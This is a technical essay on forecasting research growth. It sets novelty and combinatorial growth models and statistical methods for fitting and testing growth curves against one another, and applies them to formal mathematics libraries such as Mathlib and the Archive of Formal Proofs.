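In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) model this idea with an urn of coloured balls. At each step they draw a ball at random, record its colour, and return it with ρ extra balls of the same colour. If the colour has never come up before, they also add ν + 1 balls of colours not yet in the urn. The parameter ρ represents the tendency to reuse what is familiar, and ν the new possibilities that a novelty opens up.

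Counting the balls leads to Heaps' law. Each novelty uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so after D novelties the urn holds about νD balls of unseen colours. The total number of balls is about ρn + (ν + 1)D. The chance that the next draw is new is therefore

dD/dn ≈ νD / (ρn + (ν + 1)D)

If ν is smaller than ρ, D becomes small compared with n, and the right-hand side approaches (ν/ρ) · D/n. The solution is D ∝ n^(ν/ρ), which is Heaps' law with β = ν/ρ. If ν is larger than ρ, a constant share of draws, (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), is new, and D grows in proportion to n. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn scheme by Hoppe, in which novelties do not trigger further novelties and the number of colours grows only as the logarithm of n.

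Tria and colleagues found Heaps' law in four kinds of record: words in texts, songs and artists in listening histories, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags that people attach to online content. The law alone is weak evidence for the adjacent possible, because randomly shuffling a sequence leaves its pattern of growth largely intact. Their better evidence is that related items clustered in time more than in shuffled versions of the same data, as one would expect if novelties trigger each other. But none of the four records concerns research, and many of the novelties were new only to one person, such as a listener hearing an artist for the first time. Tria and colleagues call the extension to innovation speculation.

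Heaps' law is a function of n, not time, so turning it into a growth curve requires a second assumption about how fast attempts accumulate. If the total number of papers grows 20% a year and β is 0.5, the number of distinct ideas grows about 9.5% a year and doubles every 7.6 years, while the number of papers doubles every 3.8. If papers instead accumulate at a constant rate, with the same β, ideas grow as the square root of time. A short series is also a problem because the exponent ν/ρ describes long sequences. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) needed a separate expression for the early part.

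The adjacent possible can also lead to a much more dramatic curve. Kauffman is one of the four physicists and biologists behind *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022), where TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible". Their equation counts the ways to combine existing items:

N(t + 1) = (1 − d) · N(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(N(t), i)

Here d is the share of items that drop out in each step, C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that succeed, and the sum runs over combinations of two or more items. If every combination succeeds and no items drop out, a stock of 2 items grows to 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

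Making large combinations harder only postpones the explosion. Starting from two items, the explosion took 144 steps when each additional ingredient made success 100 times less likely, and 1,392 steps when each made it 1,000 times less likely. Cortês and colleagues also studied a version in which people mostly improve single items and seldom combine them. Growth was then almost perfectly exponential until the explosion, with essentially no warning in the curve. A close exponential fit therefore can't rule out either a later acceleration or levelling off.

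The two models give such different results because only the urn limits the number of attempts in each step. Each draw from the urn produces at most one novelty, so D can never grow faster than n. In the TAP equation, the number of attempts in each step grows with the number of possible combinations. Real fields have a finite number of people and computers to try things out, so the urn's restriction is more realistic. Cortês and colleagues mention a possible version of the TAP equation limited by the number of inventors but leave it for later work.

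### Rovai's equation

Rovai combines recombination with a growing risk of redundancy. Each mathematical identity that his programs keep makes some other candidates redundant, since a program could derive those from it. Suppose each find makes a share μ of all candidates redundant. If these shares are equal and independent, the chance that a random candidate is still new after N finds is (1 − μ)^N, or approximately e^(−μN) for small μ. If the programs propose candidates at a rate proportional to N^k, the result is

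dN/dt = K · N^k · e^(−μN)

While μN is small, the last factor is close to 1, and for k below 1 the count grows roughly as a power law with exponent 1/(1 − k). To find where growth per period peaks, differentiate the right-hand side with respect to N:

K · N^(k−1) · e^(−μN) · (k − μN)

For positive k, growth rises until N = k/μ and falls afterwards. If k = 0.5 and each find makes a thousandth of the candidates redundant (μ = 0.001), growth peaks at 500 finds. Rovai places the transition at about 1/μ, or 1,000 finds in this example.

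After the peak, growth slows sharply but never stops. If N approached a ceiling L, its growth rate would have to approach zero, but at N = L the rate is K · L^k · e^(−μL), which is still positive. To see how N behaves in the long run, rearrange the equation as N^(−k) · e^(μN) dN = K dt and integrate. For large N this gives approximately

N ≈ (1/μ) · [ln(μKt) + k ln N]

The second term grows far more slowly than N, so N rises roughly as (1/μ) ln t. With μ = 0.001, every tenfold increase in elapsed time adds a little over 2,300 finds. On a chart with linear axes, the curve would soon look flat, and a reader could easily think N had reached a ceiling.

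### The formula Rovai fits instead

Rovai's equation has no simple closed-form solution, so for fitting he uses what he calls a practical surrogate:

N(t) = a · t^k / (1 + μ · t^k)

He keeps the letters k and μ, but they no longer have the same meanings.

| | Rovai's equation | The formula he fits |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth | t^(1/(1−k)) for k below 1 | t^k |
| Meaning of k | How strongly output depends on the stock | The early exponent itself |
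| Meaning of μ | Share of candidates that one find makes redundant | How soon the curve bends: it reaches half its ceiling when t^k = 1/μ |
| Peak in growth per period | At N = k/μ, for positive k | None if k is 1 or less |
| Long run | Rises without limit, roughly as (1/μ) ln t | Approaches a ceiling of a/μ |

Differentiating the fitted formula shows what kind of curve it is:

dN/d(ln t) = kN(1 − μN/a)

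This is the logistic equation with time replaced by its logarithm. Rovai therefore derived a curve without a ceiling from an argument about redundancy, but then fitted one that belongs with the fixed-pool models.

The change in k's meaning affects how to read his estimates. On his five longest runs, the fitted k lies between 0.77 and 0.95. If that were the k of the differential equation, the count would initially grow as time raised to a power between 4.3 and 20, but the largest early exponent he measured in any run was 1.15. As an early exponent, a k in this range is unremarkable. However, it also means that the fitted curve slows from the first step and has no peak, whereas the differential equation with a positive k produces one.

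The estimates of μ have a similar problem. Rovai takes 1/μ, between 909 and 1,667, to be the number of finds at which growth starts to level off, and notes that the runs ended with about that many. But in the fitted formula, 1/μ is a value of t^k, not a number of finds. The count at half the ceiling is a/(2μ), which also depends on a, so the agreement between 1/μ and the final counts is not evidence for the redundancy argument.

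The derived curve also doesn't match the data before any levelling off. If k lies between 0 and 1, the early exponent 1/(1 − k) must be greater than 1, because a larger stock speeds up the search. Only 11 of Rovai's 592 short runs had an exponent above 1, and the averages for his three mathematical domains were 0.71, 0.78 and 0.36. Solving b = 1/(1 − k) for k gives −0.41, −0.28 and −1.8. A negative k would mean that the programs proposed fewer candidates as their stock grew, whereas recombination should produce more.

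The low exponents don't refute the equation, though. A simple power law ignores the starting stock, which can flatten the early part of the curve on a log-log chart. With K = 1, k = 0.5, a starting stock of 100 and no redundancy, the solution is N = (10 + t/2)², whose eventual exponent is 2. Between steps 1 and 30, the count rises from 110 to 625, an average log-log slope of 0.51. Redundancy could also have lowered the exponents if it had already begun to matter in the short runs. But then μN would not have been small, as the early power law requires, and the short runs could not test the exponent it predicts.

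So the claim that theory and fit agree has little support. A good fit would show that the counts slow down roughly as the substitute formula describes, which is useful for short-range forecasting. It would not show that redundancy causes the slowdown, because several explanations are compatible with the same fit. It also can't establish a ceiling, because the substitute formula adds a ceiling that the theory doesn't have.

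A fairer test would be to solve the differential equation numerically, include the starting stock, and fit K, k and μ directly. Researchers could then compare the fitted μ with a separate measurement of the share of candidates that each find makes redundant. Rovai outlines how to calculate that share from the rules for building mathematical expressions, but has not yet done so.

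## Fitting the curves, testing them and stating the error

A curve that closely fits past counts may still forecast badly, so a careful forecaster plots the series on two kinds of axes and fits several curves, always including a straight line and a plain exponential. The forecaster then compares their predictions for years left out of the fit and reports a range instead of a single number.

### Plotting the series

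Exponential growth is a straight line with slope r on log-linear axes, which plot the logarithm of the count against the date. Power-law growth is a straight line with slope b on log-log axes, which plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the time since a start date. If the chosen start date is too early, the power-law line starts steep and flattens, and if it is too late, the line steepens. A bend on the log-log plot may therefore only mean that the forecaster chose the wrong start date.

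A line that bends downwards on log-linear axes counts against a constant growth rate, but power laws and logistic curves both bend that way. Plotting the stock's yearly growth rate against its size can help separate them. The growth rate stays level for an exponential. For a logistic curve, it equals r(1 − N/M), so it falls in a straight line to zero at the ceiling M. For a power law, it falls quickly at first, then more slowly, and never reaches zero. Yearly growth rates are noisy, though, so a short series may not show the difference.

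Whether to fit a curve to the cumulative total or to the yearly number depends on what is growing. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, advises fitting an S-curve to cumulative sales for a new product, because its market will eventually fill up, but not to cumulative figures for something like the Internet, which is here to stay. He fitted Microsoft's revenue both ways and got very different forecasts. By the same reasoning, one might fit the cumulative number of papers for a single technique that researchers will exhaust, and the yearly number for AI research as a whole.

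In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) nearly always prefer the cumulative curve because fitting it is numerically more stable. That is a fair reason to estimate the curve's parameters from cumulative totals, but not to estimate the error from them, because they hide most of the year-to-year variation.

### Errors on raw counts and on logarithms

Most fitting programs minimize the sum of squared errors. With raw counts, the last few points largely determine the fitted curve. Suppose a count grows at a continuous rate of 0.35 a year, and a curve misses it by 10% in each of sixteen years. The last year contributes half of the total squared error, and the last three years contribute 88%. A poor fit to the early years therefore adds very little to the total.

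If the program works with logarithms instead, a 10% miss counts the same in every year, and the last three years contribute three sixteenths (19%) of the total. Logarithms are usually the better choice because growth curves describe percentage changes.

Logarithms cause trouble when counts are very small. A count of zero has no logarithm, and a step from 4 papers to 6, which could easily be chance, counts as much as a step from 4,000 to 6,000. Starting the series once the yearly count reaches a few dozen avoids most of the problem.

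### Why fit scores mislead

R-squared is the share of a series' variation that a curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation in a steadily rising series. For example, if a count grows exactly as the square of its age in years, an exponential fitted to the logarithms of its values from age 10 to age 20 has an R-squared of 0.99. But the exponential is 1.9 times too high at age 30 and 4.1 times too high at age 40.

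In this example, the true values lie below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle, a pattern that R-squared doesn't show. Errors that come in runs like this are autocorrelated, which means the error in one year helps to predict the error in the next. Fits to cumulative totals almost always have autocorrelated errors, so an R-squared above 0.99 for such a fit is very weak evidence for any particular curve.

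The Akaike information criterion (AIC) tries to correct for the fact that a curve with more parameters can always fit more closely. For a least-squares fit to n points with k parameters, leaving out a constant, it is

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

where RSS is the sum of squared errors. The curve with the lowest AIC wins, so an extra parameter has to reduce the first term by more than 2 to be worth including.

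This form of AIC assumes that errors are independent, so it overstates the evidence in the data when they are autocorrelated. Suppose an extra parameter cuts RSS by 10%. With ten yearly points, the first term falls by 10 × ln(1/0.9), or about 1.1, and the simpler curve has the lower AIC. If the forecaster splits the same ten years into 120 months and the parameter again cuts RSS by 10%, the first term falls by 12.6, and the more complex curve has a much lower AIC. But if errors last for a year or more, the monthly points add little information about the trend, and the result changes mainly because AIC treats their errors as independent.

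AIC also can't compare a curve fitted to raw counts with one fitted to logarithms, or a curve for the stock with one for the flow, because the scores then describe different data.

Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 paper by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known growth curves. Even then, measures of fit alone were a poor guide to which curve had produced the data. R-squared and AIC can still rule out curves that fit badly, but choosing among the rest requires data that weren't used to fit them.

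### Testing on held-out years

In a held-out test, the forecaster picks a cut-off date, fits each curve only to earlier data, and scores its predictions for later years. The score should again use logarithms, so that forecasts of twice and half the true value count as equally wrong. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues polled put validating forecasts among their highest priorities, and a held-out test lets forecasters start without waiting years for new data.

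Testing a curve at one cut-off isn't enough, as even a few yearly totals of computer science papers on arXiv show. There were 911 papers in 2004, about 14,700 in 2013, 59,288 in 2020 and 70,084 in 2022. Each forecast of the 2025 total in the table comes from a curve drawn through two of these points. The power-law column gives results for start dates of 1995 and 1990.

| Cut-off | Points used | Straight line | Exponential | Power law |
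|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2004 and 2013 | 33,000 | 599,000 | 114,000–154,000 |
| 2020 | 2013 and 2020 | 91,000 | 161,000 | 129,000–133,000 |
| 2022 | 2013 and 2022 | 89,000 | 118,000 | 105,000–107,000 |

Authors filed 136,823 papers in 2025. With a 2013 cut-off, the exponential forecast is more than four times too high and the straight line is about four times too low, while the power law is within 17%. The power law also does best with a 2020 cut-off. With a 2022 cut-off, which follows two slow years, the exponential comes closest, though it is 14% too low. Someone who tested only the 2022 cut-off would have picked the exponential, which failed badly over the longer period.

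A full test would use every year's total and score every later year. It would also include a logistic curve, which two points can't determine because it has three parameters. Even a full test may conflict with AIC or with a second held-out test, just as two tests disagree about the growth of Mathlib.

The largest comparison of this kind concerns the cost of technologies, not the volume of research. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer memory to beer. The series ran for 10 to 39 years. At each possible cut-off, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. The formulas included two well-known ones:

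- Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost fall by a constant percentage a year. It is exponential growth with a negative rate.
- Wright's law makes cost fall as a power of cumulative production, on the idea that manufacturers learn by making things.

One of the other four was Wright's law with a one-year lag, and another, Goddard's, used annual production. The last two combined simpler laws. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's used annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's used time and cumulative production.

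Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but gave large and inconsistent errors on later years, so they dropped it before the final comparison, which used 37,745 forecast errors. The formula by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse than Wright's at long horizons, probably because of its extra parameter. This supports keeping a plain exponential among the candidates, since extra flexibility can improve the fit while making the forecast worse.

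Moore's and Wright's laws were hard to separate because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology. If production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate m, cost is inversely proportional to production raised to the power m/g. Wright's law then gives nearly the same forecast as Moore's, although the explanation is different. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between their forecasts is weak evidence that either is right. Likewise, if the number of AI researchers has grown exponentially, a forecast of AI output based on the date and one based on the number of researchers may agree and both be wrong.

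### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

A ceiling has almost no effect on a count that is still far below it. Suppose three fields each start with 100 items and a growth rate of 0.35 a year. One grows exponentially, and the other two follow logistic curves towards ceilings of 100,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
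| 3 | 286 | 285 | 281 |
| 6 | 817 | 811 | 762 |
| 10 | 3,312 | 3,209 | 2,507 |
| 15 | 19,057 | 16,020 | 6,581 |
| 20 | 109,663 | 52,329 | 9,172 |

At year 6, the exponential and the higher logistic curve differ by less than 1%. The lower logistic curve is 7% below the exponential, a gap that database revisions could easily produce. By year 15, the exponential is 2.9 times the lower logistic curve.

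Telling the curves apart is harder than the table suggests, because a forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a rate of 0.338 instead of 0.35 matches the lower logistic curve at years 0 and 6 and stays within 2% of it in between. By year 15, that exponential has reached about 16,000, which is 2.4 times the logistic value. With six years of ordinary data, a forecaster could not tell from any fit score which of the two curves was right.

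Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%. Modis later reported the same result with 95% confidence and 40,000 fits, so the exact confidence level is unclear.

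In the example, the field with a ceiling of 10,000 doesn't reach half of it until just after year 13. The rule is also awkward to apply, because knowing whether the data cover half of the curve requires knowing the ceiling. And the simulated data came from logistic curves, whereas a forecaster can't assume that research output follows one.

When the data stop before the inflection point, a fitted S-curve tends to put the ceiling too low. Modis, who by his own count had fitted more than 15,000 S-curves, warns that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. He compensates by running several fits with different weights and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, although that was within the error he would have expected.

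Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling tend to be close to twice the current level, and early estimates of the inflection point tend to be close to the present. At year 6 of the example, doubling the current level would suggest a ceiling of about 1,500 or 1,600, when the true ceiling is 10,000 or 100,000. They recommend treating an estimate made before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth started slowing very early. They cite forecasts of peak oil as a long-running example. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising.

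They also ran a small simulation, with a true ceiling of 1 and five noisy observations before the inflection point. Over 500 runs, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look more accurate than it was, because it assumed in advance that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely, so an estimate based on no data would have averaged exactly 1. The noise was also larger than the true value of each of the first three observations. The simulation supports the claim that knowing the growth rate helps, but it gives little evidence of how well anyone could estimate a ceiling that might be anywhere between 10,000 and 100,000.

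Better data would not always show where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Two fields on such curves, with different ceilings, would have identical histories up to half of the lower ceiling, so even unlimited perfect data from that period could not tell them apart. A similar problem could arise in AI research if the first institutions to take it up had plenty of money and later ones did not, because the early growth would contain no information about the later institutions.

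Knowing a curve's upper limit independently of the fit is more useful than fitting the data more closely. For example, a share can't exceed 100%, and a conference can't accept more papers than it has room for. If a forecaster doesn't know the limit, showing the forecast under two or three assumed limits is more honest than publishing only the one the fitting program returns. Sigmoids fitted to time horizons have the same problem.

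### Turning growth into a range

Even if exponential growth continues, the forecast will be wrong. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large the error should be. Like Nagy and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond studied technology costs, but the mathematics is the same for a count.

They treat the logarithm of the series, y, as a random walk with drift:

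y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is average growth per year, and n(t) is a random shock whose standard deviation K is called the volatility. In a trend-line model, a good year has no effect on later years, so the series soon returns to the line. In a random walk, every shock permanently shifts the series, so the forecast starts from the latest value rather than the trend line.

The natural estimate of μ from the last m yearly steps is the total change in y divided by m. It uses only the first and last values, as the arXiv example did for the exponential. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y plus τ times this estimate, and its error has two sources:

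- Each future year adds a new shock with variance K², which makes τK² after τ years.
- The estimated drift is itself wrong, with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year, so it contributes τ²K²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is the sum:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the history, m. At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the average growth rate.

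For example, with K = 0.15, the volatility Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panel prices, and m = 5, the standard deviation five years ahead is 0.15 × √10, or 0.47. A normal distribution has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which here is 0.93 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of e^0.93 ≈ 2.5 in either direction. Ten years ahead, the factor is 5.

That range is too narrow because it treats K as known, when K is also estimated from only five steps. The correct distribution is Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal. With four degrees of freedom, the 95% range extends to 2.78 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

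| Assumptions, with K = 0.15 | 95% range, 5 years ahead | 95% range, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, m = 5 | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 5.0 |
| Student's t, m = 5 | Factor of 3.7 | Factor of 9.8 |
| Student's t, m = 5, autocorrelated growth | Factor of about 5 | Factor of about 19 |
| Student's t, m = 16 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 3.6 |

If the central forecast is 10,000 items in ten years, the normal distribution gives a range of about 2,000 to 50,000, and Student's t widens it to about 1,000 to 98,000. The central forecast is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is higher because the range extends much further above the median than below it.

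The row for autocorrelated growth allows for fast years tending to follow other fast years. It uses the strength of autocorrelation Farmer and Lafond found in their data, and their formula is only approximate when m is as small as 5.

### How the ranges performed

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They used 53 technologies, moved the starting date forward a year at a time, and based each forecast on the five yearly steps before that date. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so they judged the results against simulated datasets with the same overlaps instead of treating each forecast as independent evidence.

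The errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m predicts. But the mean squared error was about twice what the simple random walk implied, and adding autocorrelation to the model closed that gap. With this correction, the errors closely followed a Student's t distribution. Errors also shrank as the history lengthened from 4 steps to 16, which suggests that growth rates were stable enough for older data to be useful.

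The match is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of autocorrelation so that the predicted errors would match the observed ones, and averaging direct estimates from the individual series gave a much lower value (0.25 instead of 0.63). They also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen significantly over the full record, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have known. Removing half of the remaining 53 at random made little difference, but that check doesn't show how much excluding the 13 mattered. Even among the technologies they kept, costs fell somewhat more slowly than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years.

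Nagy and colleagues provide a rough cross-check. The square root of their logarithmic error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose by about 0.025 a year. Squaring this and converting from base-10 logarithms gives a typical error of a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. These are typical errors, not 95% ranges, so they are compatible with the much wider limits above.

### Applying the method to research counts

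Both tests used unit costs, so the ranges for counts of papers or models rest on an analogy until somebody runs similar hindcasts on many such counts. Counts can also be far more volatile. Epoch's yearly numbers of notable models, which fell, rose and fell again from 2017 to 2020, give K ≈ 0.56, nearly four times the 0.15 for solar panels. Three yearly changes are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show that a forecaster shouldn't borrow the solar value.

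The cumulative totals for the same years give K ≈ 0.06, about a ninth of the value for yearly output. Part of that difference is real, because most of next year's cumulative total already exists. The rest is misleading, because the formula assumes independent shocks, but the total's growth rate stays high or low for several years when yearly output does. A safer way to get a range for the cumulative total is to simulate many future paths for yearly output and add each one to the current total.

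The up-and-down pattern of the notable models also raises doubts about the random walk itself. If a bad year usually precedes a good one, the shocks partly cancel out, and a trend line through all the points may forecast better than a line that starts from the latest value. A forecaster can include both among the candidates and compare their errors on the held-out years.

A range of this kind gives some protection against an unseen ceiling, but only for a while. In the example with three fields, a forecaster at year 6 who used the exponential with K = 0.15, m = 5 and Student's t would give a 95% range of about 2,400 to 154,000 for year 15. Both logistic curves are well inside that range at year 15. By year 25, the range would start at about 12,000, which is more than a field with a ceiling of 10,000 could reach. The formula allows for errors in the estimated growth rate but assumes that average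 growth stays constant, so long-range forecasts need separate scenarios for a slowdown.

A published forecast should therefore include the median, the range, the probability that the range is meant to cover, and a list of the curves that the forecaster tried. It should also include K, m and the cut-off dates, so that readers can redo the calculation when new data arrive.

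## A worked case: libraries of formal mathematics

A formal library is a collection of definitions, theorems and proofs written in a language that a computer program can check step by step. The program, called a proof assistant, rejects any proof that has a gap. Mathlib uses the proof assistant Lean, the Archive of Formal Proofs uses Isabelle, and Mathematical Components uses Rocq, formerly Coq.

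These libraries avoid several problems with counting papers or models. Nobody needs a classifier to decide what belongs in them, and software records the date of every change. Old items also have to keep working. The editors of the Archive of Formal Proofs test its entries continuously against the current release of Isabelle, and Mathlib accepts a change only if the whole library still passes its checks.

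The choice of unit still matters. *Periodic reports* (Testa, 2024) gives totals for Mathlib on a single day in May 2024 that range from 157,759 to 262,537 theorems. The higher totals include theorems that Lean generates automatically and those in Lean's own core library. Lean's check only guarantees that a theorem is correct, so a trivial lemma counts as much as a famous result.

### How fast the libraries have grown

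*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mathlib began in 2017 and had about 1.9 million lines in 2025. It puts the Archive at 4.8 million lines and Mathematical Components at 150,000.

Mathlib's contributors have argued about the shape of its growth. In October 2021, Rute (2021) proposed in *Accurate description of mathlib's explosive growth* that the library be called "exponentially growing", because it had nearly doubled in size each year for four years. Johan Commelin, one of its maintainers, replied that growth had surged during the second wave of covid but now looked quite linear. Two months later, in the thread *mathlib growth*, Commelin (2021) observed that the number of contributors was rising but the number of lines they added each month was not. Floris van Doorn, another maintainer, disagreed because the number of commits (recorded changes) per month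 was clearly going up, and suggested that commits might have become smaller.

Year-end figures from the Lean community's 2021 retrospective support both. The total number of commits grew 91% that year, but total lines grew only 64%. Each commit in 2021 added 56 lines on average, compared with 79 over the library's earlier history.

The Archive of Formal Proofs accepts submissions of self-contained articles, like a journal. It had 14 articles at the end of 2004, its first year, and 205 at the end of 2014, doubling every 2.6 years on average. *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, by Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, reports 1,018,800 lines in April 2015 and describes the growth in lines as roughly linear, with a fluctuating rate that trended upwards.

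The Archive grew faster than a straight line would have predicted. Extending the average of the first eleven years, about 93,000 lines a year, would have given two million lines by August 2025, less than half of the 4.8 million that Baanen and colleagues report. The 2015 count leaves out empty lines and the later one may not, but empty lines make up less than a fifth of Mathlib, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. The Archive's lines grew about 16% a year over the decade, doubling every 4.6 years. An exponential based on the early article counts would have been too high, reaching 1,042 articles by early 2021. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Statistics* list that number alongside 5.5 million lines, which is more than the August 2025 count, so the Archive probably reached 1,042 articles after that date.

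The Archive's own chart of lines over time assigns each article's current size to the year the article first appeared, as Makarius (2017) pointed out in *AFP statistics*. If an author adds 10,000 lines to a ten-year-old article, the chart dates those lines ten years too early, which makes early growth look faster and the whole curve flatter. Tobias Nipkow, replying in *AFP statistics*, estimated that, as a first approximation, people eventually modify every second line of an article. These later changes don't distort the number of articles over time.

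### Rovai's simulated libraries

Rovai tested growth curves on both simulated and real libraries. The simulations were 592 short runs: 162 in arithmetic, 182 in Boolean logic and 248 on list operations. Each run lasted about 30 rounds. In each round, the program tested pairs of expressions on random inputs and added matching pairs to its library as general rules. The runs varied in how the program generated expressions, the expressions' maximum depth, the number generated per round, and whether a filter rejected rules that the program could already derive.

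Rovai then trained a standard machine-learning model, built from decision trees, to predict a run's power-law exponent from its settings. On held-out runs, its R-squared was about 0.82, both for arithmetic and Boolean logic together and for lists. But when Rovai trained it on arithmetic and Boolean logic and tested it on lists, R-squared was −0.84. A negative value means that always guessing the average would have been more accurate.

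The main reason was the filter. It helped growth in arithmetic and Boolean logic, so the model predicted that it would help with lists too. But the filter rejected nearly every list candidate, and 42% of the list runs had an exponent close to zero. When Rovai trained the model on all three domains and included each run's domain as an input, R-squared was 0.88. Forecasters therefore can't assume that what drives growth in one field also drives it in another.

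Even the 0.82 may be too optimistic. Rovai repeated the same settings with different random seeds and divided the runs at random between training and testing, so the training set could have contained near-copies of test runs. Testing the model only on combinations of settings left out of training would show how well it predicts results for new combinations.

The simulations also give only modest support to the power law itself. Rovai used AIC to compare four curves on 213 of the short runs. The power law came first in 16% of them and a straight line in 22%. A stretched exponential, which adds an exponent on time to the ordinary exponential, came first in 49%.

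To look for levelling off, Rovai extended five list runs to 500 rounds. He compared a power law, a stretched exponential and the formula with a ceiling that he uses in place of his own equation. The formula with a ceiling had the best AIC on the data used for fitting in all five runs, once those data covered at least 200 rounds. But when he fitted the curves to only the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law forecast most accurately in all five. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, ranged from 11 to 130 rules, compared with 78 to 504 for the formula with a ceiling. The libraries ended with between 912 and 1,210 rules, so some of the forecasts from the formula with a ceiling were badly wrong.

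Rovai explains that the runs had barely begun to level off, so a curve fitted to the first 100 rounds put the ceiling too low. This is the usual problem with fitting a ceiling to early data. He also estimated the parameters' uncertainty by refitting the curves with resampled errors. The ranges were very narrow for four of the runs, but errors in a cumulative series tend to persist, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. In the fifth run, the parameter that should make the curve level off came out negative.

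### Rovai's forecasts for Mathlib and Mathematical Components

For Mathlib, Rovai used 60 months of data from the Lean 4 version's repository, May 2021 to April 2026. He fitted the curves to the first 30 months and forecast the remaining 30, separately for commits and new files. New files are the better measure of the library's size, because many commits only tidy or repair existing material. For Mathematical Components, he had 129 months of commits. The last two columns of the table give the root-mean-square error on the months left out of the fit.

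| Cumulative series | Final total | Power law | Formula with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib commits | 56,954 | 79,261 | 15,821 |
| New Mathlib files | 9,762 | 23,896 | 3,279 |
| Mathematical Components commits | 3,083 | 471 | 31,704 |

The formula with a ceiling did about seven times better on Mathlib's files, and the power law did 67 times better on Mathematical Components. Rovai concludes that levelling off is visible only in libraries that have reached that stage of their life cycle. This is hard to test without an independent way of telling which stage a library has reached, because a library that keeps growing can always be said not to have reached it yet.

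Both losing formulas greatly overestimated the counts, as the size of their errors shows. For Mathematical Components, a forecast between zero and the true count could be wrong by at most 3,083, but the formula with a ceiling had a typical error ten times as large. When Rovai fitted that formula to all 129 months, its levelling-off parameter was slightly negative, which makes the curve accelerate instead of flattening. Something similar probably happened in the held-out test, so the test is weak evidence about whether Mathematical Components is approaching a ceiling.

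The results have several other weaknesses. The study is a preprint by a single author, and each real library has only one cut-off date. Rovai's attempt to fit the formula with a ceiling to all 60 months of Mathlib files failed, with an R-squared of 0.02 against 0.97 for the power law. He thinks the fitting program got stuck on a poor solution, which is plausible, but he could have tried other starting values. He also writes that the power law fits the full Mathematical Components series best, but the stretched exponential has a slightly better AIC score in his own results (1,078.9 against 1,082.8, where lower is better).

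Rovai tested neither a plain exponential nor a straight line on the real libraries. A stretched exponential normally includes the plain one as a special case, but its fit to Mathlib's commits failed to converge, and Rovai reports no result for it on the files. The study therefore doesn't show whether Mathlib's growth is exponential, the subject of the 2021 debate, or whether a straight line would have done better than all the curves he tried.

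### The import from Lean 3

The most serious problem is that the training months include a bulk import. Mathlib was originally written for Lean 3, and Lean 4 is in effect a different language. Baanen and colleagues report that volunteers, helped by a translation program, began moving the main body of the library to Lean 4 in October and November 2022. Over ten months they ported roughly a million lines, or about a dozen files a day. That makes about 3,600 files, more than a third of all the additions Rovai counts over five years.

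The community declared the port complete on 16 July 2023 (Mennicken, 2024, *Plots of mathlib4 and lean4 lines of code over time*). Rovai's training data end three months later, so they contain about a year and a half of preparatory work, a surge, and a sudden slowdown because there was nothing left to import. Rovai calls the port a "step-change" and takes it as a sign that Mathlib may have passed its growth peak. But people had written most of the imported mathematics years earlier, so the surge shows how fast they could translate it.

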